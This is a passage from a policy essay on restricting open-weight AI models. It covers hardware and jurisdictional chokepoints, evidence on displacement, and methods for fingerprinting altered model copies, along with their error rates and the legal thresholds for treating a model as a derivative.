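*The Open Weight Paradox* proposes building the checks into the hardware. Chips would produce verifiable records of what they run, and would limit large jobs that lacked such a record. This could prevent some dangerous uses of weights while still letting people download them. But the paper acknowledges that the chips already in data centres would need replacing or exempting, and that governments could misuse a worldwide system for checking what computers do.

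Someone without the right chips can still run a large model slowly. Kimi K3 uses about 52 gigabytes of weights for each token. An ordinary computer could store the whole model on a fast drive and read in the weights each token needs. At seven gigabytes a second, that takes about seven seconds per token, or two hours for a 1,000-token answer. A patient person might accept that for a few questions, but an AI agent that needs a million tokens to work through a company's network would take 86 days. The estimate is rough, since the computer can keep some frequently used weights in memory, but hardware clearly limits long hacking jobs more than short answers about chemistry.

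Quantization helps less with Kimi K3 than with most models, because Moonshot already stores most of its weights in four bits. Storing them in two would halve the file to 700 gigabytes, which still needs five of the 141-gigabyte chips, and would probably make the model worse. Quantization makes a much bigger difference to smaller models. One with 32 billion weights takes 64 gigabytes at sixteen bits per weight and 16 gigabytes at four, small enough for a gaming computer with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. People can run a model that size without a cloud company, so the government has no provider to instruct.

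Memory requirements seem to affect what people make. Cui and colleagues note that a popular image model runs in 8 gigabytes of memory, while a popular video model needs 24. Images made up two-thirds of the fake sexual material they found. They think the hardware is part of the reason, although video also costs more when people use a paid service. The other third was video, so the higher memory requirement slowed people down but didn't stop them from making it.

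Limits on hardware would mostly fail to restrict armed forces, large companies with their own chips, and criminals who can manage with a small model, but they would exclude many people nobody is worried about. The *Paradox* cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions offering the graphics chips used for AI. A university in a country without such a region already has to rent these chips abroad, and an identity check designed in Washington could cut off that access too.

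### When the developer is in another country

The chokepoints are in different countries, so the effect of a national rule, such as a US ban on publishing or hosting a certain model, depends heavily on where the developer is.

| Where someone could stop the weights | Model from California | Model from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | The US can forbid release | Only China can |
| Hugging Face | The US can order removal | The US can order removal |
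| A hosting site in China | Little US influence, but the file may never get there | Little US influence |
| US cloud companies | The US can forbid hosting | The US can forbid hosting |
| Cloud companies elsewhere | Need their own government's help, or pressure over chips | The same |
| Peer-to-peer copies | None if the developer obeys and nobody steals the file | Beyond practical control |

The first row may be enough for the Californian model. With the Beijing model, the United States can act only after the release, when copies may already be in dozens of countries. It could still make the model harder for Americans to use by acting against the hosting sites and cloud companies that MacCarthy mentions.

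A government can also block foreign sites at its border. China blocks Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. The block makes the site harder to reach from inside China, but foreigners can still get Chinese models there, including Kimi K3. An American block on Chinese hosting sites would inconvenience Americans who obey the law without affecting copies in Europe, and it would need a kind of internet control that the United States has mostly avoided.

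The developer's home government therefore has the strongest position. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads Beijing's October draft of export controls as a sign that it could shut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. A cutoff would matter a great deal because, by mid-2026, about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face were based on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. But Qwen models had also been downloaded more than a billion times by then, and a Chinese rule couldn't reverse those downloads.

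The United States and China have not agreed to restrict the release of weights, but an agreement between them would cover most of the world's frontier developers before they publish any. The *Paradox* cites an estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters in 2025, and China about 15 per cent. The two governments could miss a French or Emirati developer, but they would have far fewer companies to watch than there are people with copies of published weights.

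### Does restriction push people out of sight?

The *Paradox*, which appeared in April 2026, argues that limits on open models can make things worse. It predicts that people who can't get the models legally will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators see less of what they do. The argument applies only to restriction "without governed alternatives", and the paper accepts that supervised cloud access at subsidised prices would keep more people visible to regulators.

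The evidence it offers is weak, because hardly any of it concerns restricted weights. Its main example is chip smuggling. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. This shows that buyers will evade a limit on something valuable, but also that evasion can be slow, expensive and risky. Copying a file is none of these, so the smuggling evidence understates how easily weights would move. It also doesn't show what would happen to oversight.

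A Gartner survey found that 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees were breaking a company rule, probably for convenience, and many of the tools would have been hosted services whose providers could see the requests. The *Paradox* also cites the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million models, but restriction can't have caused that growth because publishing weights was legal at the time.

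Image models provide better evidence. The copying from Civitai to Hugging Face and the archive was displacement, and the organisers described it that way. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 4chan users shared more models and related files in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban. The study calls this "possible displacement", which seems right, since the spike was brief and could have had another cause. None of this research measured whether total use fell, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

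The argument also overstates how much oversight there was to lose. Hugging Face can count downloads but can't see what people do with a model on their own machines. If a user who was going to run it privately gets it from a torrent instead, regulators lose little more than a download record. The loss is greater when a customer switches from an American cloud service that filters requests to a foreign one that doesn't. Limits on cloud services that run models are therefore more likely to reduce oversight than limits on downloads.

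### What friction is worth

Kamachee and colleagues argue that limits can still help once a model is out. They cite research on piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. Anyone determined could still find a free copy, but enough people didn't bother. Many of those who make fake sexual images are teenagers with little technical skill, so an extra hour of searching may deter many of them. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who gave up on pirated films could buy the same films legally, whereas what these teenagers want isn't sold legally.

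How much it helps to remove a model from the main hosting sites depends on who does the harm. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, 950 casually and 50 with determination, and removal stops 80 per cent of the casual users and none of the others. If everyone does the same amount of damage, stopping those 760 people cuts the harm by 76 per cent. If each determined user does a hundred times as much damage as a casual one, the harm falls by only 13 per cent. Fake sexual images are closer to the first case, and an attack with a virus is closer to the second. Hacking has some of both, since unskilled criminals cause many small losses and organised groups cause the largest ones.

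Businesses respond to legal risk more reliably than individuals do, because they have auditors, insurers and customers who ask what software they use. National Law Review warns companies subject to American export controls that the way they use a Chinese model can put them in breach. Washington has also considered making hosts liable, which could have a similar effect, since even a modest risk might persuade a cheap host to drop such a model. Most open-weight developers have chosen permissive licences, so this pressure has to come from governments.

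Criminals benefit from the work businesses do on released models, even though businesses aren't the main target of a limit. Companies pay for fast hosting, fix bugs in the software that runs the models and write guides for beginners. MacCarthy accepts that a ban would drive dangerous models underground but expects them to be less attractive there. Lower appeal is plausible for the largest models, which need regular maintenance as well as chips.

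## What a detection scheme would have to recognise

If a court orders a hosting site to remove Kimi K3, the site can easily find the page with that name. A copy that somebody has fine-tuned, compressed and uploaded as "Test model" is much harder to find, and a copy on a disk in a private office is harder still. Inspectors enforcing a limit on holding weights need a way to recognise altered copies, and the law has to define how much alteration turns a copy into a different model.

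### Where an inspector could look

An inspector might look for a stored file, a transfer between machines, or a running model.

| Target | What the inspector can see | Whose permission it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file | All the weights, unless the owner has encrypted them | The owner or the hosting site, or a court |
| Transfer | The two addresses, the time and the amount of data, but rarely the contents | The network operator, or a court |
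| Running model, from a customer's account | Its answers | Nobody's, beyond opening the account |
| Running model, from the operator's side | The weights, the model's internal numbers and the load on the chips | The operator, or a court |

Transfers are the least informative signal. A 1.4-terabyte upload from a home connection stands out, but it looks much like a video studio's nightly backup. A 16-gigabyte quantized model is smaller than many video games. Public file sharing is easier to monitor, because anyone who joins a BitTorrent group can check the file and see the other members' internet addresses. Film companies use this method to find people who share films.

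### Why an exact match fails

The simplest way to recognise a file is by its hash, a short code computed from its contents. Two different files practically never produce the same hash, so a match is close to proof that the files are identical. A site can check each upload against a long list of forbidden hashes almost instantly.

But changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. In the tiny model that estimates house prices with the numbers 2,000 and 50,000, changing 2,000 to 2,001 raises the estimate for a house of 100 square metres from 250,000 to 250,100. That difference hardly matters to a buyer, but the new hash no longer matches the old one.

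People routinely change model files without trying to hide anything. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, quantization stores them at lower precision, and converting a model to another file format changes the bytes even if every weight stays the same. A site could hash each layer separately to catch copies in which some layers are untouched, but it would still miss most quantized copies and any add-on file, such as a LoRA, that contains only the changes.

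To recognise altered copies of a model, a detection scheme needs a fingerprint, a measurable trait that survives ordinary changes. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which a model already has, from watermarks, which someone adds deliberately. A watermark is useful only if the developer cooperates before release, whereas an inspector could fingerprint Kimi K3 today without asking Moonshot.

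### Fingerprints from the weights

Comparing two models weight by weight doesn't work well, because the order of the numbers inside a layer is partly arbitrary. Two files can hold the same numbers in different orders and behave identically. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) avoids this problem by calculating quantities that don't depend on the order.

1. From each of the first eight layers, take two tables of weights called the query and key matrices, *Q* and *K*. The model uses them to decide which earlier words matter for the current one.
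2. Multiply them together in two ways, as *QKᵀ* and *QᵀK*, where ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns.
3. Take the 256 largest singular values of the first product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the second. Both kinds of number describe how strongly a matrix stretches or shrinks what it multiplies.
4. Scale each list to a standard length. The fingerprint is then 8 × 2 × 256 = 4,096 numbers, however large the model is.
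5. Add up the absolute differences between two models' fingerprints. A total below 24 counts as related.

Quantized copies of Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 were less than 0.02 from their originals. Fine-tuned versions were about 0.5 to 21 away, and the most distant was one that Alibaba had trained heavily on code. The closest unrelated model was 34.5 away.

The researchers chose 24 because it fell in that gap. But a version of Llama 2 that others had pruned from 7 billion weights to 1.3 billion scored 23.3, only just below the threshold. Pruning, which removes part of a model to make it smaller, changed this fingerprint more than any fine-tuning in the tests.

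*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which uses a different set of weights and reduces each model to eight numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, fine-tuned relatives scored at least 0.97 and unrelated models at most 0.23. Quantization lowered this method's scores the most, though they stayed above 0.91. A change that leaves one fingerprint intact can weaken another, so an inspector would want more than one test.

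Both teams mostly tested models with about 7 billion weights, one four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3. Zhang, Xu and Zheng had to adapt their method for Qwen2.5, whose query and key matrices differ in size, and may need to change it further for newer designs.

### Fingerprints from activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads a text. To record them, an inspector has to run the suspect model with access to its internals, which takes more computing than reading the weights file. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compare how the activations change from layer to layer.

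1. Run the same 200 texts through the original and the suspect model, and keep the texts secret.
2. Record the activations for the last token of each text after every layer.
3. For each layer, measure how much it changed the activations, how that change compares with the previous layer's, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point.
4. Put the measurements on a common scale, and match the layers by depth if one model has more of them.
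5. Average the similarity across all texts and layers. A score of 0.5 or more counts as related.

The team tested this on 56 models from seven families and classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly. Fine-tuning hardly affected the score, even after 700 billion tokens of further training. The score averaged 0.91 after pruning and 0.88 after quantization. Merging lowered the score most, to about 0.81 between a merged model and each of its three parents.

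Three earlier activation methods did badly on the same pairs. REEF flagged every unrelated pair as related, and the other two flagged 98 and 71 per cent of them. Tang and colleagues think this is because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways, whoever built them.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) nevertheless reports a perfect score for REEF. The test was to identify which of six families each derivative came from, so the correct answer was always among the options. An inspector scanning a public site mostly finds models unrelated to the forbidden one, and a method that always names the most likely parent would flag all of them as derivatives.

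Xu and Sheng's own fingerprint is the direction in which a model's activations shift when it reads a harmful request instead of a harmless one. In their main test, it matched all 76 derivatives to the right family. Similarity to the original was at least 0.97 after quantization and between 0.67 and 0.79 after merging. A distilled relative of Llama 3.1 scored only 0.53 to 0.63 against most of its siblings, and a pruned one about 0.3. Unrelated models scored below 0.1.

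This fingerprint is based on a model's refusals, but the copies that worry a regulator most are often those whose refusals somebody has removed. Xu and Sheng tested two such models, and the similarity fell to about 0.5. That is still well above the level for unrelated models, but two models are a very small sample.

### Fingerprints from answers

A customer of a hosted service sees only the text it returns. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that fingerprints taken from this text are less reliable than those that use the weights, because answers vary from one request to the next. Their great advantage is that an inspector doesn't need to be given access to the weights.

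*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) exploits the fact that language models are bad at producing random output. When asked for a string of random digits, each model is biased in its own way.

1. Ask the genuine model and a range of possible substitutes for short random strings, many times over.
2. Turn each answer into 179 measurements, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the repeats are.
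3. Train a classifier on these to judge how typical an answer is of the genuine model.
4. Use the practice answers to fix a cut-off and a number of questions before contacting the suspect service.
5. Put the questions to the service and count the untypical answers.

The researchers simulated services that secretly sent 30 per cent of requests to another model. With 80 questions, the method caught these services 85 per cent of the time on average and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of honest ones. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too hard to tell apart. Many of those pairs were closely related models.

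The test also reacts to lawful differences. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of companies hosting the same open-weight model, because of quantization and differences in software. Detecting such differences would help a customer who paid for the full-precision version, but a regulator looking for unlicensed models could mistake them for violations.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test built to tolerate such differences. It measures how surprising each answer would be coming from the advertised model, corrects for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the remaining outliers. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it caught services that diverted a tenth of their traffic to a substitute at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. It caught nothing in one case, where the substitute was the model's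 previous version, run on the developer's own platform. When another provider ran that version, the test caught it 69 per cent of the time.

Both tests check whether a service is running the model it advertises. They suit a regulator who has licensed one model and suspects the operator of using another. Recognising an unknown derivative of a forbidden model from its answers is harder, and neither test was designed for it.

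### How often a small diversion escapes

Suppose a service with a licence for one model quietly sends a tenth of its queries to an unlicensed one. An inspector asks 20 secret test questions at random times. Each has a 90 per cent chance of going to the licensed model, so the chance that at least one reaches the other is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88 per cent.

This assumes that the inspector recognises every answer from the unlicensed model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin give the general formula. If a service diverts a share *d* of its queries and the inspector recognises a diverted answer with probability *q*, then *m* independent questions catch it with probability

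1 − (1 − *dq*)ᵐ.

If the inspector recognises only half the diverted answers, they will catch the service 64 per cent of the time with 20 questions, and will need about 41 to get back to 88 per cent. Honest services also produce odd answers. If one in a hundred of the licensed model's answers looks wrong, an inspector who acts on a single odd answer will accuse 18 per cent of honest services after 20 questions. Requiring several odd answers reduces false accusations, but the inspector then has to ask more questions.

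The questions also have to be secret and independent. A service that recognised an inspector's account could send all the account's queries to the licensed model, and 20 questions would then be no better than one.

### When false alarms outnumber real ones

Scanning a large site raises a different difficulty. Suppose a site holds two million model files, and 1,000 of them are derivatives of a forbidden model. A fingerprint test detects 99 per cent of the derivatives and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other files. It produces

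0.99 × 1,000 = 990 true hits, and

0.001 × 1,999,000 ≈ 2,000 false ones.

About two-thirds of the flagged files are innocent, although the test is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If there were only 100 derivatives on the site, 95 per cent of the flagged files would be innocent. Deleting flagged files automatically would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong, so someone has to review the hits. At half a day each, the 3,000 or so in the example would take about seven specialists a year.

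A second test with the same error rates would cut the false hits to about two and keep 980 of the true ones, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. Two fingerprints that both rely on the attention weights might well misclassify the same models.

A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is also better than anyone has demonstrated. When a test makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Tang and colleagues' test made no errors on 672 unrelated pairs, so its false alarm rate could be as high as 0.45 per cent, which would mean about 9,000 false hits on this site. Even this limit is too low, because the pairs all came from the same seven families and so were not fully independent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 independent comparisons without an error. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting how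 many true cases a test finds at a fixed false alarm rate, and a regulator should require this.

### How far is a derivative still the same model?

A fingerprint gives a distance, and the law has to specify what that distance means. The 24 in *SELF* marks a gap between two groups of models that the researchers happened to test. It has no legal significance and doesn't indicate whether a model is dangerous.

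A legislature could define the forbidden model by descent, so that anything made from its weights counts, however much people have changed it. This definition fits what fingerprints measure, but it covers too much. If a hospital pruned a forbidden model to a fifth of its size and retrained it to sort appointment letters, the result would probably still match the original's fingerprint, even if the pruning had destroyed every dangerous ability. The definition would also forbid a model merged from three others if one was forbidden and two were lawful.

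The law could instead stop treating a derivative as the original model once somebody has trained it enough. The EU uses a similar test, set at a third of the original training compute, to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. Under that threshold, Code Llama would still count as Llama 2, because Meta trained it on 500 billion tokens, about a quarter as many as it had used for Llama 2. But such a rule would let anyone who could afford the compute keep training a forbidden model until it legally became a new one.

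A definition based on tested ability would best fit the reason for having a limit. It would exempt the hospital's letter-sorter and cover any dangerous model, whatever model it was derived from. But nobody can run a full set of biology and hacking tests on two million files. The most workable rule is probably to presume that the ban covers any file with a matching fingerprint, just as the EU uses its compute threshold as a presumption. The holder could rebut this by showing that the model lacks the abilities that led to the original ban, even after hostile fine-tuning.

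### Distilled models

A distilled model may contain none of the forbidden weights. DeepSeek made several small models by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1. In the *SELF* tests, the distance between these models and the Qwen and Llama models they started as was less than 5. An inspector would find them when searching for derivatives of Qwen or Llama, but probably not when searching for derivatives of R1, even though R1's answers made them good at reasoning.

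*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that finding the teacher is a separate line of research. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes detecting distillation as "quite difficult" when only the finished model is available. Detection is easier with an earlier version of the same model for comparison, but a developer suspected of copying may not have published one. Some candidate teachers may also have learned from each other. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, which would suit a case where the teacher is closed.

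Developers can prepare by watermarking their own models. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector flagged about 80 per cent of texts from students of a watermarked teacher and about 1.4 per cent from students of an unmarked one. An inspector could build strong evidence by collecting many texts from one student. That evidence would show only that the student had learned from the teacher, not how much of the teacher's ability it had acquired.

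A limit on holding weights should therefore not count distilled models as copies. If it did, the government would have to prove which model each one was distilled from, a question it has already disputed with Moonshot over Kimi K3. A rule based on tested ability can cover dangerous distilled models, regardless of which models they were distilled from.

### Private machines and the cost of searching

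All these methods need access to either the model's file or its outputs, and a detector would have neither if the model ran on a private computer and served nobody else. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was getting more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and they say even researchers find it hard to track where open models go and what people do with them.

Investigators would usually need a lead, such as a tip from an employee, a record of chip purchases or a message offering the file, before they could check a private machine for a fingerprint. Zhang, Xu and Zheng designed their method for the next stage, when a trusted examiner gets temporary access to confirm or dismiss a suspicion. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search a private computer, and to get one they must give a judge specific grounds for suspecting that place.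 A programme of scanning everyone's disks could not meet that standard, though an investigation that begins with a tip can.

A government might try to avoid the problem by having each computer check its own files and report only the matches. Apple announced a similar plan in 2021, under which iPhones would compare photographs with a list of hashes of known child abuse images before uploading the photographs to its cloud. Critics objected that governments could later add other material to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. That scheme would have looked for copies of known images, which are illegal almost everywhere. A search for model derivatives would rely on fingerprints with a higher error rate, and many people would have downloaded the files lawfully before the ban.

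False hits would also expose confidential work. A company's fine-tuned model can be among its most valuable secrets, and models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a hospital's version might contain fragments of patient notes. An examiner who takes a copy of a model to check its ancestry also takes this confidential material. Calculating the fingerprint on the owner's premises and taking away only that would be less intrusive. Tang and colleagues' fingerprints take up less than a third of a megabyte, even for models with a trillion weights.

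Searching hosting sites and commercial services intrudes much less on privacy, because the files are already public and the services already accept queries from strangers. A scheme limited to those would miss private copies, but it would cover the places where most people get and use models.

### Confining weights to verified sites

Searching for stray copies is so difficult that a government could try to keep the weights in a few places it can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. To monitor all use of a model, it suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watching that data centre closely.

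Exact hashes become useful again at such a site. The operator registers the hash of the approved file, and an inspector can check that the servers hold that file and no other version. Scher and Thiergart also discuss secure areas on chips that could show that the model in use is the one testers examined, but they warn that existing chips might not withstand attack by a determined state.

Some of their measures need little new technology. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips and the outside world, leaving enough capacity to send out text but too little to join a large training run elsewhere. A restriction like that would slow theft without preventing it. If a site serves 1,000 users at 100 tokens a second each, and a token takes about four bytes, it sends out 400,000 bytes a second. At that speed a thief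 could copy Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes in

1.4 × 10¹² ÷ 400,000 = 3.5 million seconds, or about 40 days.

The site would therefore have to check what it sends as well as how much.

Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even at short notice, given political will and access for inspectors, but they say most of the technical tools need years of development. They expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well. These may matter more than any of the hardware, because inspectors can confirm what happens at declared sites but need an insider to reveal undeclared ones.

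Confinement works only for weights that have never been public. It would also deprive everyone outside the approved sites of the main benefits of holding a copy. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to keep some of those benefits. People could download a model and run it on their own machines, but it would work properly only with a permission code from the owner for each request. A hospital could use the model without its records leaving the building, and the owner could refuse permission to dangerous users.

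No one can yet build the full version. Cheng and colleagues prove that perfect protection is impossible against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, and the strongest design they describe depends on cryptography that is far from practical for large models. Their working version uses fingerprints and financial penalties to make unauthorised use unprofitable. The threat of a fine might persuade a business to pay its licence fees, but a fine imposed afterwards gives little protection against someone who wants the model for an attack.
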